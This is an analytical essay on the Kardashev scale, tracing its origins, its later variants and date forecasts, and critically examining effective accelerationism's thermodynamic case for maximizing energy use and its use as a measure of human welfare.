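# The Kardashev scale as a goal in effective accelerationism and in Elon Musk's plans

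## What the Kardashev scale measures

The Kardashev scale ranks civilizations by the power (energy per unit of time) they use, measured in watts. In its familiar form, a Type I civilization uses the energy of a planet, Type II the output of a star and Type III the output of a galaxy. The Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev devised it in 1964 for the search for extraterrestrial radio signals, and for decades its users were mostly astronomers. Some people now treat moving up the scale as a goal for humanity. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants faster technological progress, above all in AI, and opposes most regulation of it, first appeared in May 2022 in a newsletter by four pseudonymous writers. In December 2023 Forbes identified one of them, "Beff Jezos", as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Verdon wants civilization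 to climb the "Kardashev gradient", his phrase for the direction of rising energy use, and defends this aim with an argument from thermodynamics. In 2026 Elon Musk made climbing the scale part of the stated purpose of two of his companies, the rocket maker SpaceX and the AI developer xAI, which plan to run AI computation on solar-powered satellites.

### A sum about transmitters

Kardashev addressed a much narrower question in his 1964 paper, *Transmission of Information by Extraterrestrial Civilizations*. He wanted to know how powerful a radio transmitter must be for astronomers in another star system or galaxy to pick it up with ordinary equipment. He assumed that the transmitter radiates equally in all directions. Its signal spreads over the surface of an ever larger sphere, so a dish of area A at distance d catches A / (4πd²) of the transmitted power. At twice the distance, the dish catches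 a quarter as much power, and a weaker signal carries fewer readable bits per second.

*A qualitative classification of extraterrestrial civilizations* (2020) restates Kardashev's central result that a civilization needs about 4×10^26 W, the output of the Sun, to send 3×10^5 bits a second over about 3 megaparsecs (roughly 10 million light-years). Many galaxies lie within that distance, so there are many possible senders.

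Humanity used about 4×10^12 W in 1964, 10^14 times less than a Type II civilization. Range falls with the square root of power, so even if humanity had used all its energy to broadcast, its signal would have reached only about one light-year at the same data rate and with the same receiver. The nearest star is more than four light-years away. As Nielsen points out in *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014), Kardashev therefore concluded that civilizations like ours listen while much more powerful ones transmit.

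Kardashev's three types follow from this, with his figures converted here from ergs per second to watts. Type I has a "technological level close to the level presently attained on the earth" and uses about 4×10^12 W. Type II can harness the energy of its own star, about 4×10^26 W, the same figure as in the transmitter calculation. Type III has energy on the scale of its galaxy, about 4×10^37 W. Ćirković (2016), reviewing the scale's first half-century, insists that Kardashev meant it as a practical guide to what searchers might detect, not as a theory of what makes a civilization advanced.

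Even as a guide to signalling, the scale depends on the assumption that a civilization broadcasts in all directions. Robert Gray, an American researcher who revised the scale in 2020, calculated the power needed to signal across 1,000 light-years. A broadcast in all directions takes about 10^15 W, more than fifty times what humanity uses, but a beam between two 300-metre dishes pointed at each other takes about 10^7 W, which is within reach now.

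Kardashev also estimated when humanity would reach Types II and III, assuming that its power use grows by 1% a year. At that rate, a tenfold rise takes ln 10 / ln 1.01, or about 231 years. Going from 4×10^12 W to Type II, at 4×10^26 W, takes 14 tenfold rises, or about 3,200 years. Reaching Type III, at 4×10^37 W, takes 25, or about 5,800 years. These estimates depend only on the starting point, the target and the growth rate, not on any engineering. The assumed growth rate has already proved too low. At 1% a year, humanity would have reached a little over 7 terawatts (TW, or 10^12 W) by 2025, but it reached about 19 TW.

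### Sagan's decimals

Kardashev's scale is very coarse, with a factor of about 10^14 in power between Type I and Type II. The American astronomer Carl Sagan proposed a finer one in his 1973 book *The Cosmic Connection*. He set Type 1.0 at 10^16 W and Type 1.1 at 10^17 W, adding a tenth of a type for every factor of ten. He placed humanity at about 0.7.

Kardashev's Type II uses 10^14 times as much power as his Type I, and his Type III uses 10^11 times as much as Type II. Sagan described each gap as a factor of about ten billion, or 10^10. Spacing the types evenly meant raising Type I by a factor of 2,500, from 4×10^12 W to 10^16 W. Humanity was Type I by definition on Kardashev's scale, but it fell well short of Sagan's threshold. Sagan gave no reason for choosing 10^16 W.

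The usual formula for a civilization's decimal position, its K value, is

K = (log10 P − 6) / 10,

with P in watts. Jiang, Feng and colleagues, in *Avoiding the Great Filter* (2022), credit it to Sagan, and so do many others. But Sagan's book contains no equation. Gray went looking for the origin, and the earliest version he could find was in a Wikipedia article of November 2004. The formula is a later reconstruction, though a faithful one: it returns 0.7 for 10^13 W, the figure that Sagan had in mind for the Earth of 1973. It does drop one qualification. Sagan spoke of the watts that a civilization can muster for interstellar communication, and the formula takes all the power it uses for any purpose.

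The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (6×10^20 joules), up 1.7% on the year before. Dividing that by the roughly 31.6 million seconds in a year gives an average power of about 19 TW, or 1.9×10^13 watts. The logarithm of 1.9×10^13 is 13.28, and subtracting 6 and dividing by 10 gives a K of 0.73 for 2025. The same calculation gives the other values in the table.

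| | Power (W) | K | Multiple of 2025 power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity in 1964 (Kardashev's Type I) | 4×10^12 | 0.66 | 0.2 |
| Humanity in 2025 | 1.9×10^13 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Sagan's Type 1.0 | 10^16 | 1.00 | about 500 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 1.74×10^17 | 1.12 | about 9,000 |
| The Sun | 3.8×10^26 | 2.06 | 2×10^13 |
| Kardashev's Type III | 4×10^37 | 3.16 | 2×10^24 |

Humanity's score of 0.73 means it has covered 73% of the ten tenfold steps from one megawatt, where K is zero, to 10^16 W, the power of a Type I civilization. Because each step is tenfold, humanity uses only about 0.19% of Type I power and would need some 500 times more to reach it. A civilization using 73% of Type I power would score 0.99. The score is easily misread as a percentage of Type I power. One reader of Centauri Dreams' *Toward Kardashev Type I* (2022) read it that way and wondered why the last stretch should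 take centuries. The article itself makes a different mistake, giving the score as "0.728 percent".

Large changes in power therefore change K only slightly. Between 1800 and 2015 humanity's power grew about 27-fold, while K rose from 0.58 to 0.72. Errors in the power figure also have little effect on K. Jiang and colleagues calculated a K of 0.728 for 2018 from International Energy Agency (IEA) data, and the Energy Institute's figure for 2025 gives the same value after seven more years of growth. The two bodies count energy differently, but the difference is hard to see in K because the scale is logarithmic.

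### Which Type I?

Sagan's threshold now exists alongside Kardashev's, and further versions have followed. The physicist Michio Kaku, whom Nielsen quotes, defines a Type I civilization as one that uses all the sunlight that strikes its planet, and adds that it might control earthquakes and the weather. In 1994 Guillermo Lemarchand described Type I as close to contemporary civilization and, in the same sentence, as equal in energy to the sunlight falling on Earth. Those two amounts of energy differ by a factor of about ten thousand. *A qualitative classification of extraterrestrial civilizations* is similarly inconsistent because it defines Type I as possession of "all energy of its planet" and then gives Kardashev's figure of 4×10^12 W.

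Jiang and Das (2025), in *From Earthbound to Stars*, set an even higher threshold. They averaged the sunlight reaching potentially habitable planets around stars of the Sun's class and got a range of 2.03×10^17 to 2.78×10^17 W. Earth receives 1.74×10^17 W, so humanity could capture all the sunlight that reaches the planet and still fall below this threshold.

Whether humanity has reached Type I depends on the definition. Under Kardashev's, it did so in 1964. It would need to use 500 times as much power as it does now to meet Sagan's definition, and about 9,000 times as much to meet Kaku's.

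Gray's 2020 revision simplifies much of this. He keeps the formula but drops the Roman numerals and Kardashev's Type I, which he thought no longer useful because it described the Earth of a particular year. The whole numbers 0 to 4 stand for 10^6, 10^16, 10^26, 10^36 and 10^46 W, which he labels biological, planetary, stellar, galactic and observable universe. The lowest level, one megawatt, is roughly what a thousand people can produce in a burst of effort. The labels fit nature only loosely, since the Sun comes out at 2.06 and the Milky Way at about 3.1, but Gray accepts this to keep the steps even. The K values in current use are in effect Gray's, even when people credit them to someone else.

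### Forecasts of the date

In the best-known forecast, Jiang and colleagues predict that humanity will reach 10^16 W in 2371. They projected fossil fuels, nuclear energy and renewables separately, starting from IEA data that go back to 1971. They assume that fossil fuel use grows at its historical rate until 2030, then falls to 1% of that peak by 2050, in line with international net-zero emissions targets. They also assume that nuclear and renewable energy grow exponentially throughout, at 2.5% a year according to Live Science's *Humans could become a truly interplanetary species within 200 years, physicists claim*.

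At that rate clean supply roughly doubles between 2018 and 2050. Fossil fuels still made up 86% of world supply in 2025, so a doubling cannot replace them, and the model implies that humanity moves down the scale before it moves up. Jiang and colleagues accept that progress may halt or reverse in the short term. After 2050 the model relies entirely on compound growth. This is a little awkward, because they criticize an earlier forecast of 2347, 24 years before their own date, as too simple and too optimistic because it merely extrapolates exponential growth.

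Any such date depends mostly on the assumed growth rate. Starting from 19 TW, growth of 2.5% a year reaches Type I, at 10^16 W, in about 250 years, and Kardashev's 1% takes about 630. The Energy Institute's 1.7% for 2025 gives about 370 years. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026*, which tracks demand, reports growth of 1.3% for the same year, which gives about 485 years, more than a century longer.

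The newest forecast deserves less weight than its precision suggests. Jiang and Das predict Type I in 2271, using their higher threshold of 2.03×10^17 W and assuming that nuclear energy grows by 1.57% a year. With the same nuclear growth, their simulation reaches the lower threshold of 10^16 W only in 2635. This cannot be right, because a growing civilization passes the lower threshold first. At the roughly 4% a year that they fit to renewable energy, reaching the higher one should take about 75 years longer. They attribute the discrepancy to a higher growth rate, but both runs use the same rate.

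### What a K value leaves out

K measures the energy a civilization uses, regardless of how much of it does useful work. According to the Energy Institute's review, about two-thirds of the world's energy supply ends up as waste heat, and an electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol car. If humanity eliminated all that waste and kept every current useful service, its K would fall from 0.73 to 0.68.

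K also does not track welfare closely. According to the same review, over the past 75 years energy demand rose six-fold, the world economy grew 14-fold and average life expectancy rose from 47 to 74 years. K rose by about 0.08 over the same period.

The scale also leaves out knowledge, and astronomers have proposed other rankings that address this. The British astrophysicist John Barrow suggested ranking civilizations by the smallest things they can manipulate, from buildings down through genes and atoms to elementary particles. *A qualitative classification of extraterrestrial civilizations* ranks them by whether they take their environment as it is, alter it, alter themselves to suit it or merge with it, and holds that a civilization could move up this ranking without using more energy. Ćirković considers a society of uploaded minds living in tiny, very efficient hardware, which could know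 a great deal and hardly register on Kardashev's scale. He keeps the scale anyway because searchers have some hope of detecting large amounts of power from afar, whereas a quality such as resilience to disaster would be hard to see. That is a good reason for astronomers to use the scale, but it has no bearing on what a civilization should want.

Sagan also saw this gap, and in the chapter where he added decimals to the Kardashev scale, he proposed a separate lettered scale for stored information. Type A has 10^6 bits, fewer than any human society that we know well, and each later letter means ten times as many. He rated what survives of ancient Greek civilization at C, Periclean Athens at perhaps E, and the world of 1973, with some 10^14 bits, at H, though by his own rule it should be I. Gray later gave equal standing to power, information, population and the mass of everything a civilization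 has built. He scored the Earth of 2015 at 0.72 for power, 1.50 for information, 0.99 for population and 0.75 for constructions, but offered no theory of how the four are related.

None of these scales measures political order. A planet that uses 10^16 W has a K value of 1.00 whether it is a world federation or a set of warring states. Popular accounts often present Type I as a unified planetary society, an idea that Nielsen compares to the "world city" of the Greek planner Constantinos Doxiadis and does not find anywhere in Kardashev's paper.

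## The thermodynamic argument for climbing the scale

Effective accelerationists base their case for climbing the Kardashev scale on thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work. Verdon and another pseudonymous founder of the movement, "bayeslord", set it out in 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points that they describe as "quickly put together". The argument can be reconstructed as four premises:

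1. Fluctuation theorems, a family of results about systems that exchange heat with their surroundings, tie the irreversibility of a process to the entropy (roughly, disorder) that it produces.
2. Matter driven by an outside energy source therefore tends towards arrangements that dissipate more, meaning that they turn more free energy (energy that can do work) into waste heat.
3. Life, intelligence, markets and civilizations are such arrangements, so the universe "exponentially favors" their growth.
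4. People should follow this "will of the universe".

The text of the Notes refers to free energy and the need to look for it beyond the solar system, but does not contain the word "Kardashev". On the podcast Manifold in 2026, however, Verdon described the Kardashev scale to the physicist Steve Hsu as a measure of how much free energy a civilization captures, and called climbing it "our destiny".

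### Why heat makes a process hard to undo

The first premise is sound physics. In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks published an exact relation between the probability of a process and that of the same process running backwards:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT),

where Q is the heat released into the surroundings, T is their temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The quantity kT is the typical energy of thermal jostling, about 4×10^−21 joules at room temperature. A process that releases 10 kT of heat is e^10, or about 22,000, times likelier than its reverse.

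For everyday objects the ratio is enormous. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critique of e/acc's physics posted on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of a billiard table. A 0.17 kg ball moving at one metre a second has about 0.085 joules of kinetic energy, which friction turns into heat as the ball stops. This heat is about 2×10^19 kT, so the odds against the cloth returning it and relaunching the ball are about e^(2×10^19) to one.

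But Crooks's relation compares a process only with its own reverse. Knowing that a boulder that rolled down the north side of a hill will not roll back up doesn't tell us whether boulders on that hill usually roll north or south. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) makes the same point about trajectories that absorb work, which are more likely than their own reversals but not necessarily more likely than "completely different routes" from the same starting point. The review calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial" for this reason. Getting from the first premise to the second requires comparing two different outcomes.

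### England's four terms

Jeremy England, a physicist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed the hypothesis of dissipative adaptation. It holds that, under certain conditions, matter driven by an outside source of energy tends towards arrangements that absorb and dissipate more of that energy. He said in a Quanta Magazine article, reprinted by Scientific American, that the origin and evolution of life "should be as unsurprising as rocks rolling downhill".

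The derivation that matters here is by Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*. They consider a collection of particles in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature, while a changing outside force does work on it. A Petri dish that someone keeps warm and shakes regularly would qualify. The system starts in state I and may end up in state II or state III. Lightly rewritten, their result is

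ln [P(I→II) / P(I→III)] = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ,

where each Δ is the value for II minus the value for III.

Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that belong to an outcome, so its term favours disorder. According to the LessWrong critique, *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2016), the published version, replaces this term with one for closeness to thermal equilibrium. R is the probability of returning to the start when the process runs in reverse. An outcome that is easier to undo is likelier because a low barrier speeds up transitions in both directions, so R in effect measures how easy the outcome is to reach. Ψ is the average heat released on the way there, in units of kT, and Φ corrects for how much that heat varies between runs, so reliable dissipation counts for more than erratic dissipation.

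The word "exponentially" in e/acc's argument comes from the Ψ term. Because the left-hand side of the equation is a logarithm, an outcome that releases 10 kT more heat than another as it forms is about 22,000 times more likely, if the other three terms are equal. If a barrier also makes the reverse transition 22,000 times less likely, that advantage disappears.

Perunov and colleagues illustrate this with a single particle that sits between two neighbouring states, with equal barriers on either side. Left alone, it is as likely to hop left as right. They make the energy of the left-hand state and its barrier oscillate together, so that the barrier to returning from the left never changes. If the barriers are 20 kT high, the particle becomes 22,000 times as likely to hop left as right at the most favourable moment of the cycle, and about 2,800 times as likely on average. A hop to the left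 at that moment releases 10 kT of heat and a hop to the right none, as the formula requires. They had to contrive the example to hold the return probability fixed, and they acknowledge that it is contrived.

The equation's other terms need not stay fixed for a bacterium, let alone an economy. The physicists themselves give two reasons to doubt that an earlier form of the equation "could be at all useful". It needs the probabilities of reversal, which require complete knowledge of the system's transition rates, and it depends on averages dominated by events too rare to observe. Restricting the averages to likely paths solves the second problem, but the reversal probabilities are still needed. Verdon left out these conditions when he said in a 2023 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, that configurations of matter better at acquiring free energy and dissipating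 heat are "exponentially more likely".

The formula also fits the slogan poorly because Ψ is the heat released while a state forms, whereas the Kardashev scale measures how fast an existing civilization uses energy. A state that released a lot of heat while forming may use little energy now. Perunov and colleagues also note that a driven system can release a lot of heat by cycling through the same states, in which case Φ rises as fast as Ψ and the system has no net drift.

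### Simulations and rebuttals

Horowitz and England (2017) tested the idea in *Spontaneous Fine-Tuning to Environment in Many-Species Chemical Reaction Networks* by simulating a soup of 25 chemicals. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), each run began with random concentrations, random reaction rates and a random "forcing landscape", the rules for which reactions get a push from outside and how hard. Only rare combinations of concentrations could get a strong push. The soup often settled into ordinary equilibrium. In other runs, as World Economic Forum's *This new theory for how life was created goes against everything* (2017) reports, it ended far from equilibrium, in states that harvested as much energy from the environment as possible. Over long times, the soup was biased towards these finely tuned states despite their rarity. England cautioned that a system would not necessarily acquire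 such a structure.

Kachman, Owen and England got a related result in *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space* (2017). They applied a periodic force to a collection of reacting particles, which settled into structures that resonated at the force's frequency and were stable because of the extra work they absorbed. According to MIT News's summary of her Wired article, Natalie Wolchover wrote that both experiments appeared to support England, but that the implications for real life "remain speculative". That still seems right, since the simulations show that the effect can occur in systems built with an outside drive and some arrangements that exploit it much better than others, but not how common such systems are.

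Baiesi and Maes (2017) dispute the step from dissipation to life more directly in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*. They examined molecular motors, circadian clocks and the way cells adapt to a steady stimulus, and found conditions in which dissipating more power made each work worse. They deny any general positive correlation between entropy production and the properties that support life. Those properties also depend on how a system moves between its states, which dissipation does not determine.

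A simulation of evolving replicators suggests another limit. In *A minimal scenario for the origin of non-equilibrium order* (2024), selection for fast copying also produced proofreading, which makes copies more accurate and dissipates more energy. Dissipation rose without being selected for, which seems to support e/acc, but when replicators lost fitness for each unit they dissipated, proofreading evolved only if the penalty was below a critical level. Civilizations also pay for their energy, so even if the analogy holds, any pressure to use more would depend on the price.

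Later work has extended the hypothesis, mostly to very small systems. *Quantum dissipative adaptation with cascaded photons* (2023) studies whether it holds in systems with only a few energy levels and presents its results as a step towards a general principle. *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026) studies it in another quantum model. E/acc needs the hypothesis to hold for systems as large as markets and states, and neither study tries to extend it that far.

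The recent theory most favorable to e/acc is *A Formal Physical Framework for the Origin of Life* (2026), which argues that driven systems select for dissipation over their entire history. A system may dissipate less for a while if that leads to an innovation that lets it dissipate far more later. This would support e/acc's long-run claim but make it less useful as a guide, because a decade of falling energy use would fit the theory as well as a decade of growth, provided that enough dissipation came afterwards.

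### A tree, two planets and the universe

Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that humans produce far more heat than a rock of similar mass, and that the universe therefore produces entropy more effectively if life grows. The heat comparison is correct, but it leaves out what would happen to the energy if the human were not there.

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* accepts England's derivation and uses a thought experiment to examine what it predicts. A tree and its soil sit behind a barrier that only radiation can cross. The leaves use some of the sunlight to make sugar, the tree later burns the sugar, and all the energy eventually leaves as heat. Without the tree, the same light would warm the soil and also leave as heat. Dissipation therefore gives the tree little or no advantage, while the tendency toward equilibrium favours rot, so the tree most likely dies and nothing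 replaces it.

The Earth is a fairer test because life there can spread and evolve. But the planet also receives sunlight, warms up and radiates the energy into space whether or not anything lives on it. Burning fossil fuels only releases solar energy that plants stored millions of years ago. Nuclear fission releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, but humans began it in the 1940s, much too late to explain life.

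Mercury is lifeless, but it dissipates solar energy at roughly the same rate as the Earth. It receives between 4.6 and 10.6 times as much sunlight per square metre, and its radius is 0.38 times the Earth's, so its total is between about 0.7 and 1.5 times the Earth's. The two planets differ in chemistry, temperature and history, which belong to the terms in England's formula that nobody can calculate for a planet.

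The critique is strongest for a civilization that lives on the sunlight its planet already receives, though even there the match is approximate, because plants change how much light the ground reflects. It weakens higher up the Kardashev scale. Most sunlight misses the planets and travels on through space as radiation at about 5,800 kelvin. If a Type II civilization caught it and released the same energy as heat at 290 kelvin, that radiation would carry about 20 times as much entropy. Such a civilization would therefore dissipate more than a bare star, and on this point e/acc's physics is better than the critique suggests. But dissipation is only one of the four terms, so the increase does not show that matter is likely to form such a structure.

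The claim that the universe as a whole favours growth is weaker. England's result requires an outside force that supplies fresh free energy. The observable universe has no known source of that kind and can only use up the free energy it already has. According to the critique, black holes also hold nearly all of the universe's entropy, leaving aside the cosmic event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can ever affect us. Stars hold about 25 orders of magnitude less entropy than supermassive black holes. Matter dropped into a black hole of realistic size produces far more entropy than the same matter would as food for bacteria. If the universe favoured entropy, it would therefore favour black holes over civilizations.

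### Does physics say anything about speed?

An accelerationist movement needs a claim about rates, but the second law of thermodynamics gives only the direction of change in an isolated system, not how long the change takes. At room temperature and pressure, graphite is more stable than diamond, yet diamonds do not turn into graphite within a human lifetime. Kinetics, the study of barriers and reaction rates, explains the speed of such changes. England's formula does cover finite times, but its information about speed depends on R, which has to come from detailed knowledge of the system.

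The Notes come closest to a claim about speed in an argument from biology. Verdon and bayeslord cite a theorem by the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher. In their version, a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. They infer that regulation slows adaptation because it suppresses variety, and that free markets adapt faster than central control. Verdon repeated the argument to Hsu.

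Whatever its merits for markets, this argument does not depend on dissipation. Fisher's theorem concerns heritable differences in reproductive success, so it applies to companies and laws only by analogy. It also does not specify what a population adapts to. Bacteria that evolve resistance to an antibiotic gain fitness in Fisher's sense, but their host does not benefit.

### From bias to duty

Even if physics did favour growing civilizations, it would take another premise to show that anyone ought to help them grow. A commenter on the Notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a cancer patient because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients return to the ecosystem. The doctor may be right about the nitrogen cycle, but that doesn't give him a reason to let her die. The LessWrong critique makes the same objection using infant death, which was naturally common and which people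 rightly set out to reduce.

According to the critique, someone thrown out of an aeroplane cannot choose whether to obey gravity. If people can choose whether to pursue growth, any natural tendency towards it cannot be that strong. The climb needs no advocates if it is inevitable, but if people can prevent it, e/acc has to explain why they should not, and a statement about what usually happens does not explain that.

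Verdon's best answer is that the claim is statistical. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview he said that the future will be "better and grander statistically, and we can make it so". He added that optimism and pessimism are partly self-fulfilling, so persuading people to expect growth makes it more likely. This avoids a flat contradiction, because a probable outcome can still fail to occur and may be worth promoting. But England's formula cannot be used to calculate how strongly a civilization is biased toward growth. "Better" is also Verdon's own addition, since thermodynamics might make a future grander, in the sense of using more energy, without making it better for anyone in it.

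He sounded less cautious with Hsu on Manifold, where he called progress "inevitable" and tied it to the second law. He said that people cannot stop it and can only avoid "unnecessary suffering on the way there". In the same conversation he said he would rather die than let a world government monopolize AI and stifle progress. That fear is hard to reconcile with his claim that nobody can stop progress.

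One way to reconcile the two is to read "inevitable" as a claim about civilization as a whole, which leaves individuals a choice. Verdon argues that some people will climb the scale and those who refuse will fall behind: "accelerate or die". This argument from natural selection is more serious than the appeal to the universe's will, because companies and countries do compete. But it gives a reason to accelerate only to people who want their genes, ideas or institutions to last and who expect acceleration to achieve that. Hsu asked about people who would find no consolation in superior successors if humans disappeared. Verdon replied that the wish to persist is a product of selection. That explains why people have the wish, but it doesn't show that they should give it up. Selection also doesn't guarantee successors worth having. According to the LessWrong critique, the best replicator might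 be a "mindless paperclipper", an AI that fills the universe with something worthless.

By the time of the Manifold interview, Verdon was relying less on England's ideas and more on those of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. He spoke of systems that maximize their persistence by predicting their surroundings, and said he was preparing papers with people from Friston's circle. This change makes the term "free energy" ambiguous. In Friston's theory, free energy is a statistical quantity related to how poorly an organism's model predicts what it senses, and organisms act to keep it low. In thermodynamics, it is usable energy, which Verdon wants civilization to capture in ever larger amounts. Papers that connect the two would have to explain the connection explicitly.

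They would also have to explain how values enter the argument. Verdon told Hsu that suffering is "not even an objective thing" from the standpoint of physics, and he proposed free energy capture as a better measure of progress. Yet avoiding needless suffering was the one thing he left for people to decide.

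## Energy use as the goal of civilization

Verdon also favors energy as a measure of civilization because he thinks it is easy to quantify and hard to fake. The phrase "Kardashev gradient" comes from an e/acc post that the host read to him on the Lex Fridman Podcast. The post lists four interdependent goals. The first is to climb the gradient, using nuclear fission in the short term. The others are to grow the population and the economy, build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) and travel to other planets and stars. Verdon, like Kaku, takes Type I to mean power equal to all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

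He defended this choice by comparing e/acc with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He said each movement has its own "loss function", the machine-learning term for the quantity that training tries to minimize. In his view, effective altruists count pleasure and suffering, which leads them to worry about the pain of farmed shrimp. He said this could also lead to people who feel wonderful, through a brain implant or endless TikTok, while everything around them decays. He also rejected GDP as a measure, because the value of a currency changes. He argued that energy is physical and therefore an objective quantity that "cannot be gamed", but a moment later he said only that there are "not many ways to game it".

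In the same answer he said that both movements want humanity to flourish and grow. That makes energy use a measurable proxy for that goal, and people can game a proxy by raising it without raising what it stands for. Exact measurement does not prevent this, even though a joule, unlike a dollar, means the same thing in every country and century. A hospital that counts its operations accurately, for example, can still raise the count by performing needless ones.

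### Waste and thrift

If humanity doubled its power supply and ran the extra 19 TW through electric heaters in a desert, K would rise by 0.03, more than a third of its rise over the past 75 years, but nobody would be better off. If people did everything they do today with half the energy, K would fall by the same amount.

Verdon's own company, Extropic, is trying to make AI more energy-efficient. Its *Thermodynamic Computing From Zero to One* (2025) argued that more AI per person requires either more energy per person or more AI per joule. Conventional chips use most of their energy moving bits along wires. Extropic's chips consist of small circuits called pbits, whose output flickers at random between 0 and 1. Each pbit's odds of being 0 or 1 depend on its neighbours, so signals travel only short distances, and the array produces random samples from a probability distribution programmed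 by the user. A conventional AI system has to multiply large matrices to work out the probabilities before it can sample from them.

Extropic's newest design, Z1, fits about 269,000 pbits on a chip that draws less than a watt, according to the company's *From One to One Billion* (2026). Extropic plans early access in 2027 and claims up to 10,000 times the energy efficiency of graphics processors on suitable tasks. In 2025, that figure came from simulations of small benchmarks. In *Thermodynamic Computing Becomes Cool*, published in Communications of the ACM, the researcher David Wolpert calls the technology very early-stage and expects it to take decades to reach its full potential.

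If Extropic succeeds, a data center could do the same work with a ten-thousandth of the power, and humanity would move down the Kardashev scale. The company uses a different measure. In July 2026, Extropic (2026) announced a non-binding letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million, and defined a nation's strength in the age of AI as the watts it generates multiplied by the intelligence it gets from each watt. By this measure, a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency counts as much as a 10,000-fold gain in power. On the Kardashev scale, only the gain in power counts, and it adds 0.4. Total intelligence is still a proxy, but it is closer than power use to something that people might want.

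An accelerationist can grant both cases but deny that they matter in practice. Verdon holds that companies and consumers do not put money into things that harm them, and that a competitive system moves resources to whatever helps it grow. The owner of the desert heaters would go bankrupt. But a company that halves its energy costs can sell more and expand, so the savings fund more energy use elsewhere, which economists call the rebound effect. The effect is real, but demand for computing would have to grow 10,000-fold to cancel a 10,000-fold saving. That might happen eventually, but people would still have benefited from the saving in the meantime.

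Competition also does not eliminate some kinds of waste. Bitcoin miners use electricity to guess numbers, and each miner has a reason to use more, but the network adjusts the difficulty so that more guessing overall does not produce coins any faster. Two countries in an arms race are in a similar position. Where competition does work as Verdon hopes, it does so because customers refuse to pay for what they don't want. Their preferences keep energy use tied to something useful, but these preferences are as subjective as the pleasures he wanted to leave out.

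### How much energy does a good life take?

Rob Jackson, an earth scientist at Stanford, and his colleagues compared energy supply with nine measures of well-being in 140 countries from 1971 to 2018. Stanford University's *Stanford study finds high energy use provides little benefit for health* (2022) reports that most of the measures, including life expectancy, infant mortality and happiness, improved steeply as energy supply rose, then peaked at 10 to 75 gigajoules (GJ) per person a year. Air quality kept improving up to 125 GJ. The world average in 2018 was 79 GJ, and the American average was 284 GJ.

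These results support part of the case for abundant energy. Dozens of countries use less than 79 GJ per person, the amount that the team's paper, *Human well-being and per capita energy use* (2022), treats as sufficient. Some 1.2 billion people had no electricity, and 2.7 billion cooked on stoves that fill homes with harmful smoke. More energy would give these people longer and easier lives.

Other researchers put the threshold higher. *Energy-Sufficiency for a Just Transition*, a 2020 review of 18 studies, found values from 60 to 221 GJ, with a mean of 132. All these thresholds are almost the same on the Kardashev scale. The table shows what each level would require for 8.5 billion people, the population Jackson's team expected for 2030.

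| Energy per person per year | World power | K |
|---|---|---|
| 75 GJ (top of Jackson's main range) | 20 TW | 0.73 |
| 132 GJ (mean of the 18 studies) | 36 TW | 0.76 |
| 221 GJ (highest of the 18 studies) | 60 TW | 0.78 |
| 284 GJ (United States, 2018) | 76 TW | 0.79 |
| 37,000 GJ | 10,000 TW (Sagan's Type 1.0) | 1.00 |

Even meeting the highest threshold would raise humanity only from 0.73 to 0.78 on the Kardashev scale. Sagan's Type I would give each person about 130 times the energy the average American used in 2018, a level no country has come near.

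Several of the measures behind the plateau have ceilings (access to electricity, for example, cannot exceed 100%), so they would level off even if life kept improving in other ways. Comparisons between countries also do not show how much of the early improvement energy use caused. Steinberger (2020) instead broke down changes over time and found that recent gains in life expectancy were only weakly associated with growth in primary energy use, while GDP per person was closely associated with it. Energy use therefore seems to be a fair proxy for the size of an economy but a poor one for health.

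Data from 1971 to 2018 also cannot rule out benefits from uses of energy that nobody has invented yet. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) accepts that extra resources do little today for people whose basic needs are met, but suggests that future technology could use those resources to give people much longer lives and greater mental powers. Verdon argues that a larger civilization can support more people. At 75 GJ per person per year, 10^16 W would support about four trillion people, and the welfare data do not contradict this. Whether four trillion good lives are better than eight billion is an ethical question, however, and anyone who thinks they are should measure progress by the number of good lives rather than by energy use.

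### Watts without people

E/acc does not require the beneficiaries to be human. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and bayeslord declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" of life and intelligence. The *Notes* describe Verdon as a "post-humanist", who thinks consciousness will have to move to non-biological hardware to spread to the stars.

Verdon and a colleague do care whether the successors are conscious. The philosopher Émile Torres quotes them in Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* as calling the loss of consciousness in the universe "the absolute worst outcome". The Notes dismiss the danger by treating consciousness as something any intelligence acquires once it is large and well optimized enough. On this view, "zombie" AI, which is intelligent but has no inner experience, would lose out to conscious rivals.

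The Notes give no evidence for this. A reader of *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a post by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, offered some support, arguing that evolution gave us consciousness because it was the shortest route to our abilities. That may be right about animals, but engineers can take routes that evolution could not. The same reader doubted that happiness gives much of an advantage, so conscious machines might win the competition and still be miserable.

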